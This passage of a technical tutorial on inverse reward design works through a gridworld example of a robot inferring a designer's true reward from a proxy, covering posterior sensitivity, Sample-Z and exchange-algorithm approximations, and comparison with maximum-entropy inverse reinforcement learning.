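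The same problem appears if the modeller counts grass differently. Let the grass feature be the number of grass cells minus 2, so that the lawn route scores 0 and the long route −2. The map and Alice's wishes are unchanged, but the uncalibrated score of the long route is now e⁻⁶ for a grass weight of 0, e⁻² for −2 and e⁴ for −5. This puts 99.7% of the probability on −5, whereas the original count gave each weight one third. With the normalising constant, the posterior probabilities of the three weights are 0.099, 0.436 and 0.465 under either way of counting.

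Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper gives the general result that the posterior in equation (2) does not change if every trajectory's feature counts in the training environment shift by the same vector φ₀.

First, the shift does not change the robot's behavior, because under any proxy w̃ it adds the same amount, w̃ᵀφ₀, to the total reward of every trajectory. A perfect planner still ranks the trajectories in the same order, and for a noisy planner the common factor exp(w̃ᵀφ₀) cancels when its probabilities are normalized. The expected counts for each proxy are therefore the old ones plus the shift, φ̃ + φ₀.

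Second, the extra term cancels in the likelihood. Putting the new counts into the formula gives

exp(β wᵀ(φ̃ + φ₀)) / ∫ exp(β wᵀ(φ̃ + φ₀)) dw̃ = [exp(β wᵀφ₀) exp(β wᵀφ̃)] / [exp(β wᵀφ₀) ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃) dw̃]

The factor exp(β wᵀφ₀) depends on the candidate w but not on the proxy, so it comes out of the integral and cancels with the same factor in the numerator, leaving the original likelihood.

The proposition requires the shift to add the same total to every trajectory. Adding 1 to the grass feature of every cell instead adds 4 to the lawn route and 6 to the long one. Under Alice's proxy, the lawn route then totals −16 and the long route −18, so Rob crosses the lawn. In the formal setting, every run has the same fixed number of steps, so a shift per cell adds the same total to every run. This isn't guaranteed in implementations where a run ends as soon as the robot reaches the target.

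### What the posterior can distinguish

Alice's proxy enters Equation (2) only through φ̃ in the numerator. The normalising constant runs over all proxies, so it doesn't depend on which one she wrote. Two proxies with the same φ̃ therefore give the same posterior, which is why the six long-route proxies are interchangeable when Rob plans perfectly.

How much information this loses depends on the robot model. With the noisy planner of the 2017 paper, proxies with grass weights of −2 and −5 have different expected counts. If the running example used that planner and changed nothing else, the posterior on true grass weights of 0, −2 and −5 would be 0.187, 0.480 and 0.333. A true weight of −2 would be more probable than −5, because a designer whose true weight was −5 would probably have written the stronger penalty.

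A second consequence is that, with an independent prior, the weight on a feature missing from the training environment keeps its prior, as the lava weight did, because a count of zero adds nothing to any score in equation (2). By Proposition 1, the same holds for any feature, however common, that has the same count in every behaviour. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a person who compares two trajectories across a room with a rug. Her answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal, since both trajectories end there. On Alice's map, Rob likewise cannot learn that she wants him to reach the target. For him to learn this, the map would need to include some proxy that makes him stop short of it.

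The third consequence is that reward functions producing similar behaviour in training get similar probabilities. In introducing the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that two such functions should be "treated as equally likely". This holds exactly for the lava weights but only approximately for the grass weights −2 and −5, which both make the long route best on Alice's map but have probabilities of 0.436 and 0.465.

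The gap arises because the possible mistake is larger when the true weight is −5. Crossing the lawn would reduce Alice's reward by 8 in that case, compared with 2 if the weight is −2. In the model, designers make larger mistakes less often, so a designer with a weight of −5 almost always writes a proxy that avoids the lawn, while one with a weight of −2 fails to do so 6% of the time. A proxy that avoids the lawn is therefore slightly better evidence for −5. At β = 0.1, where mistakes are common, the gap widens to 0.330 against 0.380, and it vanishes as β grows. The paper's statement is therefore accurate for a designer who hardly ever errs.

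This creates a mild preference for extreme rewards. If the modeller had allowed a grass weight of −50, it would have been at least as probable as −5. The effect is small in the running example, but the modeller's limit on the size of the weights still somewhat affects the answer, especially when β is low.

### The warning that has no effect

Suppose Alice had written −10 for lava instead of 0. φ̃ would be the same, and the posterior would still put one third on each lava weight. Rob would have learned nothing from the −10, even though it was the plainest way Alice could tell him that lava is bad.

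Whether this matters in practice depends on how Rob plans. On the test map, a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava whatever Alice wrote, while one that plans for the average reward still drives into it. A literal agent with a lava weight of −10 values the lava route at −24 and stays on the path. In this case, a robot that treats the proxy as evidence and plans for the average does worse than one that obeys the proxy. But if Alice had written +10 because she wanted Rob to collect lava samples, the worst-case planner would still avoid the lava.

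The trouble comes from the model of Alice, which assumes she cares only about what her proxy does on the training map. All three lava entries lead to the same behavior there, so under this model she writes −10, 0 and +10 equally often, whatever she thinks of lava. Real engineers presumably don't choose numbers that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple, and they leave systematic errors to future work.

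The paper's comparison with language makes the result look stranger. In the models of language use it cites, a listener imagines a speaker who picks her words for their effect on a second, purely literal listener. The planner corresponds to the literal listener. Writing −10 instead of 0 affects the planner only on maps with lava, but the inference measures effects only on the training map. If the friend looking into the crate of apples mentioned a worm at the bottom, nobody would go on assuming that she could see only the top layer.

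One possible reply to the objection is that Alice's −10 shows she had lava in mind, so the modeller's training map is wrong and should include some. If we add the third route from the previous section, which has lava on 2 of its 4 steps, five of the nine proxies send Rob through the lava, two send him along the path and one sends him over the lawn. The last, with 0 for both terrains, makes lawn and lava equally good, so Rob picks between them at random. Alice's proxy, with −2 for lawn and −10 for lava, sends him along the path. At β = 1, the posterior probability that the true lava weight is −10 is now 94%, with 6% on 0 and almost nothing on +10.

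The reply works, but it goes outside the formal problem of inverse reward design, which treats M̃ as given. Here the modeller has used the proxy to decide what M̃ is. Somebody also has to invent the lava route. If it had been 20 steps long, no sensible designer would have wanted Rob to take it even if lava were harmless, and Alice's −10 would have been much weaker evidence.

A more orderly version would have the robot infer both what Alice considered and what she wanted. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that she did and didn't think of lava. If she did, she chose among all nine proxies with the three-route map in view. If she didn't, she looked only at the original map, chose only a grass weight, and left lava at 0. A lava weight of −10 then proves that she thought of lava, so the posterior is the 94% one.

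An entry of 0 becomes ambiguous. The lava weights +10, 0 and −10 get probabilities of 0.386, 0.366 and 0.248, because a designer who had thought of lava and hated it would have penalized it. This seems the right way to read a 0 that may or may not be deliberate, but it depends on an invented probability of one half that Alice thought of lava.

The reply is convincing when a person chose the weight on purpose. It is weaker when the weight came from somewhere else, such as a template copied from another project or a reward that Alice fitted automatically to examples of familiar terrain. In those cases the number for lava is accidental, and inverse reward design is meant to ignore it. Equation (2) assumes that all untested weights are accidental.

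### How the modeller counts the proxies

The mix of available proxies affects the likelihood through the normalising constant. In the running example, only the ratio of lawn proxies to long-route proxies matters. That ratio is 3 to 6, and it comes from the modeller's list, not from anything Alice did.

Suppose the modeller instead uses a continuous range of proxies, with a grass penalty anywhere from 0.01 to 10. Rob crosses the lawn when the penalty is below 1. If the modeller spreads the proxies evenly over this range, about 10% of them make Rob cross the lawn. If she spreads them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.01 to 0.1 gets as much room as 1 to 10, two thirds of them do. The two versions contain the same reward functions and differ only in what "dw̃" means in the integral in equation (2).

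| Proxies in the normalising constant | Lawn proxies per long-route proxy | Grass 0 | Grass −2 | Grass −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine of the running example | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.436 | 0.465 |
| Penalties from 0.01 to 10, spread evenly | 0.11 | 0.217 | 0.388 | 0.394 |
| The same penalties, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 2 | 0.034 | 0.425 | 0.540 |
| Each behaviour counted once | 1 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.500 |

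These posteriors all use β = 1 and the same proxy from Alice, but the probability that she doesn't mind grass ranges from 3% to 22%, depending on the assumed space of proxy weights and how it is sampled. Many modellers would make this choice without noticing. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* assumes that each proxy weight lies between 0 and 1 and samples from that unit hypercube. This is a reasonable convention, but a different one would have given different posteriors.

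The last row of the table corresponds to a known weakness of the exponential model, which *LESS is More* (2020) describes for trajectories. If a person can go left or right and both ways are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand trajectory lowers the probability of going left to a quarter, though the person's situation is essentially unchanged. The paper's alternative model accounts for how similar each trajectory is to the others. Pitis likewise warns that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when options are near-duplicates.

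Many proxy rewards produce identical behaviour, so the likelihood is especially sensitive to how the modeller lists the weights. Counting each behaviour once removes that dependence, but it assumes, with no more justification, that a designer who didn't care about the outcome would produce the lawn route and the long route equally often.

At β = 0, Alice picks from the list of proxies at random, so the list, including its repetitions, describes what designers write when they aren't thinking about the consequences. If engineers usually start with penalties near 1 and adjust them, the modeller should put more proxies there, but whether they do is a question about people's habits that can't be answered mathematically.

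The modeller can also be wrong about which proxies Alice was able to write. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for any set of options that the person was never explicitly shown. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors by how the set the robot assumes compares with the set the human had, and by which of the two contains the best option. Suppose Alice's software requires a grass penalty of at least 2. She doesn't mind grass, but every proxy she can write sends Rob the long way round. The modeller, who believes she could have written a penalty of 0, concludes that there is only a 10% chance that she doesn't mind grass.

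*Active Inverse Reward Design* uses this dependence by letting the agent choose the set of proxies. In its example, Alice is shopping for a flight and would pay $3 to avoid an overnight one, but she forgot to say so. The agent never picked an overnight flight by mistake in training, so her written reward gives no evidence about this preference. The method then offers her two proxies that ignore layovers and differ in their weights for price and overnight flights. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight, though she would ideally buy a $7 flight. When she picks the first proxy, the agent can infer that she would pay more than $2 to avoid an overnight flight. With the full set of proxies, she would have chosen one that leads to the $7 flight, and the agent would not have learned which of the other two flights she prefers.

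## Approximating the posterior by sampling

Evaluating equation (2) for the running example requires solving nine planning problems and computing sums of nine terms. If Alice could set twenty weights to any value between −10 and 10, each sum would become an integral over a twenty-dimensional space, with a planning problem to solve at every point. Nobody can compute these integrals exactly, so an implementation has to estimate the posterior. Most of the computation and most of the potential errors come from the normalising constant over proxies.

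### One constant cancels and the other doesn't

Two unknown constants make the posterior hard to compute. One makes it add up to one over all the candidate true rewards. The usual way to avoid computing this constant is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that step from candidate to candidate and, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates, so the constant cancels because it is the same for both.

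The other constant, Z̃(w), has a different value for each candidate, so the ratio for a step from w to w′ still contains Z̃(w)/Z̃(w′). Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, called such problems doubly intractable because a Markov chain is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step also needs an infeasible computation.

Statisticians have long faced intractable normalising constants. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) uses the example of the Ising model of magnetism, in which each particle points up or down. With 300 particles, the normalising constant is a sum over more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ arrangements. Each term in that sum is quick to compute from a formula, whereas in inverse reward design each term requires running a planner to find out what the robot would do with that term's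 proxy reward.

A modeller can skip the normalizing constant only if it is the same for every candidate reward. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) works out when this holds for robots that learn from demonstrated trajectories. If the reward is linear and its weights form a vector of length one, the feature counts of the possible trajectories must form a sphere centred on zero. Maps like Alice's can't meet this condition, because step counts and grass counts are never negative.

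### The Metropolis procedure

The Metropolis algorithm is the simplest Markov chain method. For inverse reward design, with an estimate Ẑ in place of the true constant, it runs as follows.

1. Plan in the training environment with the proxy w̃ that the designer wrote, and record the feature counts φ̃.
2. Draw N proxies from the set she could have written. Plan with each of them in the training environment and store the feature counts φ₀, …, φ_{N−1}.
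3. Pick a starting candidate w for the true reward. Plan with it as if it were a proxy, record the counts φ_w, and compute Ẑ(w).
4. Propose a new candidate w′ by adding a small random change to w.
5. Plan with w′, record φ_{w′}, and compute Ẑ(w′) from it and the stored counts.
6. Compute the acceptance ratio

   a = [exp(β w′ᵀφ̃) P(w′) / Ẑ(w′)] ÷ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) P(w) / Ẑ(w)]

7. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is less than a, move to w′. Otherwise stay at w.
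8. Record the current candidate, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 4.

After enough rounds, the early entries are discarded because they still depend on the starting point. The rest are a sample from the approximate posterior. The ratio in step 6 is valid when proposing w′ from w is as likely as proposing w from w′, which is always true if proposals are drawn from a bell curve centred on the current weights. For other proposals, a must be multiplied by the probability of proposing w from w′ divided by that of proposing w′ from w.

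Suppose the chain is at a grass weight of −2, proposes 0, and uses the exact constants at β = 1. The two candidates have equal priors and both give Alice's behaviour a score of e⁻⁶, so a depends only on the constants and equals 0.0159/0.0698 ≈ 0.23. The chain therefore accepts this move 23% of the time. In the other direction a is 4.4, so the chain always accepts. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 0.23 times as long at 0 as at −2, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities, 0.099/0.436. Without the constants, a would be 1 for every move.

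Code should use the logarithms of all these quantities, because a 150-step route at β = 5 has a score of e⁻⁷⁵⁰, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

### Counting the planning calls

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify planning as the computational bottleneck in their method and suggest using robot models that plan only approximately to handle more complex environments.

The stored counts φᵢ depend on the proxy and the training environment but not on the candidate true reward, so the planner solves each sampled proxy once and the chain reuses the counts at every step. The planner must also solve each new candidate in step 5, even if the chain then rejects it. With N sampled proxies and T proposals, that makes N + T + 2 planning calls, including one for the observed proxy and one for the starting candidate. For 100 proxies and 10,000 proposals, the total is 10,102 calls, compared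 with about a million if the sampler drew and solved a new set of proxies at every step. At one second per call, the run takes about three hours instead of about twelve days.

Nearly all of the 10,102 calls compute the candidates' own behaviour. Without φ_w in the estimate, 101 calls would be enough, however long the chain ran. Whether including φ_w justifies a hundred times as much planning depends on what goes wrong without it.

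### Sample-Z and the candidate's own behaviour

Sample-Z, the sampling approximation in the 2017 paper, estimates the normalising constant as

Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ)  (3)

The sum runs over the N sampled proxies. The term in front of it is the score, under the candidate w, of the behaviour the robot would show if w itself were the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that including this term helped empirically. The running example shows why it might help.

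Suppose a modeller draws two of the nine proxies at random, allowing repeats. Both lead to the long route with probability 4/9, one leads to each route with probability 4/9, and both lead over the lawn with probability 1/9. The resulting posteriors on grass weights of 0, −2 and −5 at β = 1 are:

| The two sampled proxies | Chance | Without the candidate term | With the candidate term |
|---|---|---|---|
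| Both take the long route | 44% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.138, 0.431, 0.431 |
| One takes each route | 44% | 0.060, 0.440, 0.500 | 0.061, 0.454, 0.485 |
| Both cross the lawn | 11% | below 0.001, 0.002, 0.997 | 0.025, 0.430, 0.546 |

The exact values are 0.099, 0.436 and 0.465.

In the top row, nothing in the sample sends Rob over the lawn. Without the candidate term, every candidate's constant is 2e⁻⁶ and Rob learns nothing. The candidate term adds the missing alternative, because a designer with a true grass weight of 0 could have written 0, which sends Rob over the lawn for a total of −4. This candidate's constant becomes e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶ and its likelihood drops from 0.5 to 0.107, while the other two candidates have likelihoods of one third.

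The bottom row has the opposite gap, since the sample lacks any proxy as good as the one Alice wrote. For a grass weight of −5, the estimated constant without the candidate term is 2e⁻¹⁴, and the "probability" that Alice would write her proxy comes out at about 1,490. The candidate term prevents this. If the robot plans perfectly, no behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is optimal for w, so Ẑ(w) is at least as large as the numerator and the estimated likelihood cannot exceed one. (With the noisy planner of the 2017 paper the guarantee is only approximate.)

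Adding the observed proxy's score to the sum fixes only the bottom row, but it takes less computation because the modeller already knows φ̃ and needs no planning. With two lawn samples, the posterior becomes 0.034, 0.425 and 0.540. With two long-route samples, it is still one third each, because the observed proxy also leads to the long route.

The gaps cause larger errors as β rises, because the best alternative then makes up a larger share of the normalizing constant. At β = 5, the exact probability of a grass weight of 0 is about 1 in 22,000. The estimate from two long-route samples alone is still one third, but adding the candidate term lowers it to about 1 in 15,000.

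Hoegerman and Losey prove a version of this for demonstrations. They compare two estimates of the constant, an average over randomly sampled trajectories and the score of the single best trajectory. As β grows, the best trajectory dominates the constant, so the error from using it alone goes to zero, while a finite random sample may miss it. In their toy problem of teaching a robot the angle at which to hold a cup, ten random samples gave the smaller error at β = 0.5, and the best trajectory gave the smaller error at β = 5. Sample-Z adds the two estimates, so it should work at both low and high β, although their proof doesn't cover proxies.

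The candidate term also introduces an error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the sample were the complete list of nine proxies, adding the candidate would count its behaviour one extra time, and the posterior for a grass weight of 0 would be 0.092 instead of 0.099.

A more serious problem is that the term assumes Alice could have written the candidate as a proxy. In the earlier case, her software requires a grass penalty of at least 2, so the correct posterior is one third for each grass weight. Sample-Z with two samples gives 0.138, 0.431 and 0.431 because it counts the fact that she didn't write a weight of 0 as evidence against that weight, even though she couldn't have written it. With 100 samples the first probability rises to 0.320, close to the correct value. When the candidate rewards are richer than anything a designer could write, the modeller should leave the term out and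 draw more proxies.

### A missing β

The first term of equation (3) differs between two copies of the paper, which matters to anyone implementing it. The NeurIPS conference proceedings have exp(wᵀφ_w), while the HTML copy of the preprint has exp(β wᵀφ_w). Equation (2) implies the preprint's version, because its integral multiplies every proxy's score by β in the exponent, and the first term of equation (3) treats the candidate as one more proxy.

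At β = 1 the two versions agree, so a test at that value won't reveal the mistake. At β = 5, with two long-route samples, the correct version gives a grass weight of 0 a probability of about 0.00007, while the version without β gives it 0.063. The faulty version also violates Proposition 1. When the grass count is shifted down by 2, as in the previous section, the correct posterior does not change, but the faulty one puts 99.9% of its probability on −5.

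### When to sum exactly and when to average

If the designer actually chose from a short list, the modeller doesn't need to estimate the likelihood's normalising constant. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the constant is a sum over the proxies on offer, which has only a few terms when the agent asks the designer to pick from a handful. The researchers solved the planning problem for every proxy in their pool beforehand and stored sample trajectories, so no planning took place while the designer was answering. Their candidate true rewards also formed a finite list, so the posterior's own constant was a sum too, and they could compute the exact distribution over a million candidates without a Markov chain.

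*Active Inverse Reward Design* cut the list of candidate rewards from a million to 10,000 so that one experiment could run the original method exactly, with every candidate available to the designer as a proxy. This reduced the number of plans from a million to 10,000 and the number of scores, one for each pair of candidate and proxy, from 10¹² to 10⁸.

Exact summation is practical when the designer sets a few sliders with a few positions each, or when planning is fast enough to run for thousands of proxies. The sum is exact only for the proxies on the list. Drawing 100 proxies from a continuous range and summing over them is Sample-Z without the candidate term, and it can miss behaviours in the same way.

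*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* deliberately does something similar. It estimates the integral by averaging exp(β × reward) over proxies drawn at random from the unit hypercube, and the average needs no rescaling because the hypercube has a volume of one. It has no candidate term and samples true rewards with the Metropolis algorithm. The planner solves each sampled proxy once in each training environment before the chain starts, so the chain runs without any planning.

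This method is attractive when planning is slow and there are few weights. The robot arm in that work had four weights to tune, and a modest random sample should cover four dimensions fairly well. Coverage gets much worse as the number of weights grows. Suppose a proxy leads to good behaviour only if every weight lies in the right half of its range. Then one random proxy in 16 qualifies with four weights, but only about one in a million with twenty. The method also multiplies one likelihood per environment, so errors can compound. If a wrong candidate's likelihood is twice what it should be in each of five environments, the product is 32 times too large.

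Equation (3) is a sum in which the candidate counts as one proxy among N + 1. Adding the candidate term to an average of the samples instead gives it as much weight as all the samples together, and a larger sample does not correct this. In the running example, the probability of a grass weight of 0 would converge to 0.074 instead of 0.099 as the sample grows.

The likelihood divides by the constant, and Haran and colleagues point out that the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is generally biased, though the bias vanishes as the sample grows. For example, with two random proxies and no candidate term, the estimated constant for a grass weight of 0 is correct on average, but the estimated likelihood averages 0.063 when the true value is 0.036. Haran and colleagues describe a correction, the Russian roulette algorithm, which combines several independent estimates of the constant into an unbiased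 estimate of its reciprocal. For reward design, each of those estimates would need a new set of solved proxies.

### The exchange algorithm

Murray and colleagues found a way to make the awkward constants cancel exactly. Their exchange algorithm adds an imaginary observation to each step. Translated to reward design, it proposes a candidate w′, draws an imaginary proxy v from the distribution of proxies that a designer with true reward w′ would write, plans with v to get its counts φ_v, and accepts w′ with the ratio

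a = [P(w′) / P(w)] × exp(β (w′ − w)ᵀ(φ̃ − φ_v))

Z̃(w) and Z̃(w′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the full ratio, so they cancel. The remaining formula compares the behaviour from the real proxy with the behaviour from a proxy typical of w′. If the two match, the exponent is zero and only the prior matters.

Suppose again that the chain is at a grass weight of −2 and the proposal is 0. A designer who doesn't mind grass writes a lawn proxy 79% of the time, in which case a = e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. The other 21% of the time she writes a long-route proxy and a = 1. Overall the chain moves with probability 0.213 + 0.787 × 0.018 ≈ 0.23, the same as with the exact constants, which the algorithm never computes.

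The algorithm requires v to be an exact draw from the model of the designer. If the set of proxies is small enough to plan with every one, exact draws are easy, but so is the exact sum, so the algorithm has no advantage. For a continuous set, the modeller could use rejection sampling, drawing a proxy at random, planning with it, and keeping it with probability exp(β w′ᵀ(φ_v − φ_{w′})). If φ_{w′} comes from a perfect planner, this probability never exceeds one and the draws are exact. The running example would need 2.4 attempts on average for a grass weight of 0 and about 1.5 for −5. But if only one proxy in 10,000 produces behaviour that scores well under w′ and β is high, each step of the chain could take thousands of plans, and the next step would need new ones.

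Haran and colleagues say that exact draws are impossible or require too much computation for most models of interest. They describe double Metropolis–Hastings as a more flexible and efficient alternative, which replaces the exact draw with the end point of a second, shorter Markov chain. This method is easy to build, but it is guaranteed to reach the right posterior only if both chains grow long together.

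Hoegerman and Losey tested double Metropolis–Hastings on learning rewards from demonstrations. They compared it with ignoring the normalizing constant, estimating the constant by sampling, and replacing the constant with the maximum. In three simulated robot-arm tasks with 100 simulated people each, double Metropolis–Hastings recovered the people's rewards most accurately every time, and ignoring the constant was worst. On their toy problem, double Metropolis–Hastings took only 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of steps.

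The exchange algorithm takes more computation in reward design. Their inner chain modifies a trajectory and adds up its reward without planning, but an inner chain over proxies has to plan at every step. With 50 inner steps and 10,000 outer ones, that is 500,000 planning calls, compared with 10,102 for Sample-Z. For most reward design problems, it therefore looks better to spend the same computation on a much larger fixed sample for Sample-Z. The exchange algorithm is more useful as a benchmark on a map small enough for it to run.

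### Finding a bad approximation

Standard checks on a Markov chain, such as starting several chains from different points and comparing them, don't reveal a bad estimate of the normalizing constant. Kang, Hughes and Haran (2021), in *Measuring Sample Quality in Algorithms for Intractable Normalizing Function Problems*, explain that these checks test whether a chain has converged, not whether it has converged to the right distribution. If two chains share a sample of two long-route proxies and have no candidate term, both will converge to a probability of one third for each grass weight, and they will agree.

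The modeller should therefore repeat the whole inference with a new sample of proxies. In the running example, with two sampled proxies plus the candidate term, the probability that the grass weight is 0 is 0.138, 0.061 or 0.025, depending on the draw. This wide spread is a clear warning that the sample is too small. With 20 sampled proxies, about three-quarters of draws give a value between 0.069 and 0.121. If doubling the sample noticeably changes the posterior, the original sample was too small.

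Cases with known answers are good tests of the code. Any implementation should reproduce the exact posterior of the nine-proxy example. Shifting every trajectory's feature counts by the same amount should change nothing, and running this test at a β other than 1 will reveal the missing β in equation (3). If Ẑ is a sum, as in equation (3), and not an average, an estimated likelihood above one means that the term for Alice's proxy is larger than the sum of the terms for all the sampled proxies, so the sample has almost certainly missed the good proxies.

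Kang and colleagues also offer a test for problems with no known answer. For a correct sample, the average squared slope of the log posterior should equal its average downward curvature. They reduce the gap between the two to a single number and treat the sample as suspect if that number is above the 99th percentile of its expected distribution. In reward design, the slope depends on the average behaviour of the proxies that a designer with reward w would write, so the modeller needs a second, larger pool of solved proxies to estimate it. The test also needs continuous weights and a smooth prior, such as a bell curve, so it doesn't apply to a list of nine candidates.

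Simulated designers allow a more direct check. The modeller picks a true reward, uses the designer model to generate a proxy for it, runs the inference and measures how far the estimate is from the true reward, as Hoegerman and Losey did with simulated people. This tests only the computation, because the simulated designer follows the same formula that the inference uses, and real designers may not.

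An independent prior provides another test of the chain. The weight on a feature absent from training must keep its prior, so on Alice's map the chain should spend a third of its time at each lava weight. If it spends much less than that at −10, it hasn't run long enough. If the sample contains no −10, Rob drives into the lava even when he plans for the worst case among the sampled rewards. Ten independent draws miss −10 about 1.7% of the time, and ten successive entries in a Markov chain miss it more often because they resemble each other.

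## Inverse reinforcement learning as an approximation and as an alternative

Sample-Z's accuracy is limited by its sample of proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also propose MaxEnt-Z, which needs no sample. It replaces the normalising constant over proxies with one over trajectories, taken from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL is also an alternative to inverse reward design, because Alice could show Rob a route instead of writing him a reward.

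### Inferring a reward from behaviour

IRL infers the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas planning finds the best behaviour for a given reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Russell with introducing the problem in 1998, and notes that Kalman had studied essentially the same one in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control.

Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 assume that the person demonstrates optimal behaviour. Suppose Alice walks to the target herself and takes the long path instead of crossing the lawn. If she is optimal, her grass weight must be −1 or lower, which rules out 0 but does not distinguish −2 from −5. The assumption is fragile, because if she took the path on Monday and the lawn on Tuesday, only a weight of exactly −1 would fit both walks.

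Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) allows for mistakes and produces a probability distribution over rewards. As *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* presents it, the person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, w) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; w))

Here Q(s, a; w) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. As before, β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood of w, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior to give a posterior over w.

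Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, applies the same idea to whole trajectories:

P(ξ | w) = exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) / Z₁(w),  where Z₁(w) = Σ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) over all trajectories ξ

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this formula for their noisy robot, with the proxy weights in place of w. The name "maximum entropy" refers to the fact that this distribution is the most spread out of all distributions over trajectories with the same average feature counts, so using it adds no assumptions about the person beyond those counts. The weights that best fit a set of demonstrations make the model's average counts equal the demonstrated ones. Matching the counts is enough when rewards are linear, because two behaviours with the same average counts earn the same average reward under any weights.

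Alice's map has only one real choice, so the two formulas agree at β = 1. A person with a grass weight of 0 takes the long route 12% of the time, a person with −2 takes it 88% of the time, and a person with −5 almost always takes it. After one observed walk on the long route, the posterior probabilities of those three weights are 0.060, 0.440 and 0.500, respectively.

### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

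MaxEnt-Z uses this inference although nobody has demonstrated anything. Suppose Rob had seen β demonstrations whose feature counts averaged φ̃. The likelihood of all of them together is the product of β copies of Ziebart's formula. The numerators multiply to exp(β wᵀφ̃) and the denominators to Z₁(w) raised to the power β. This is equation (4) of the 2017 paper:

P̂(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),  where Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β  (4)

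If the prior P(w) isn't uniform, it multiplies the right-hand side. The expression differs from equation (2) only in the constant.

Rob therefore solves the training environment with Alice's proxy, records the feature counts φ̃, pretends that she gave him β demonstrations with those counts, and runs IRL. The more reliable he thinks she is as a designer, the more demonstrations he imagines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works, because they see a proxy as merely a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment. The result, like the exact posterior, doesn't change when every trajectory's counts shift by the same vector.

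In the running example at β = 1, Rob imagines one walk along the long route, so he gets the posterior above. It is close to the exact posterior of 0.099, 0.436 and 0.465.

A real map has far too many trajectories to list, but a planner can add them up by working backwards. Let V₀ be zero everywhere. With t steps left, the value of a cell is

Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp(r(s′) + Vₜ₋₁(s′))

The sum runs over the actions available in s, s′ is the cell an action leads to, and r(s′) is the reward there under the candidate w. The value of the starting cell with all its steps left is log Z₁(w). Ordinary planning takes the maximum over actions where this formula takes the logarithm of a sum, so the work per candidate is about the same. (When transitions involve chance, the modeller should use Ziebart's later causal entropy version, which respects the odds.)

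A chain of 10,000 proposals then needs 10,002 such calculations, while Sample-Z with 100 proxies needs 10,102 planning calls. MaxEnt-Z therefore saves hardly any time, but it removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, however many weights the reward has.

### Why the two posteriors differ

When Rob plans perfectly, each proxy leads to one route, so we can sort the proxies by the route they produce. Let n(ξ) be the number of proxies that lead to route ξ. The exact constant becomes

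Z̃(w) = Σ n(ξ) exp(β wᵀφ(ξ))

On Alice's map, n is 6 for the long route and 3 for the short one, while MaxEnt-Z counts each route once. A designer choosing at random would therefore produce the long route two times in three, but a demonstrator choosing at random would take it only half the time. This makes the long route weaker evidence in inverse reward design than in MaxEnt-Z, so a grass weight of 0 keeps a probability of 0.099 under inverse reward design and 0.060 under MaxEnt-Z.

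At β = 1 the two posteriors would be identical if every route had the same number of proxies, because n would be a common factor and would cancel, as when the modeller counted each behaviour once. On large maps, though, most trajectories are best under no proxy. Suppose Alice's map also had 50 ways of wandering over the dirt for 8 steps before reaching the target. No proxy on her list makes Rob wander, so the exact posterior doesn't change. MaxEnt-Z includes all 50 in its constant, and its probability for a grass weight of 0 rises from 0.060 to 0.205. With so many poor routes available, MaxEnt-Z predicts that a person would often wander whatever she thought of grass, so Rob learns less about the lawn from a walk along the path.

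A second difference appears when β is not 1. In equation (2), β multiplies the reward inside each term of the sum, which describes one choice by a person of reliability β. In equation (4), β is a power outside the sum, which describes β choices by a person of reliability 1. The table below gives the posterior on grass weights of 0, −2 and −5 under both equations, and for a single demonstration by a person of reliability β.

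| β | Exact posterior | MaxEnt-Z | One demonstration at reliability β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.289, 0.330, 0.380 | 0.289, 0.353, 0.358 | 0.266, 0.325, 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.099, 0.436, 0.465 | 0.060, 0.440, 0.500 | 0.060, 0.440, 0.500 |
| 5 | about 0, 0.5, 0.5 | about 0, 0.347, 0.653 | about 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

At β = 5, MaxEnt-Z favours a weight of −5 because a fallible person with a weight of −2 would cross the lawn on 12% of her walks. She would have only a 53% chance of taking the path five times in a row, whereas someone with −5 would almost certainly do so. At β = 50, the probability for −2 falls to 0.2%. But Alice wrote only one reward, and copying its result fifty times adds no information about her. The error comes from using a model of a fallible person to interpret the output of a planner that never strays.

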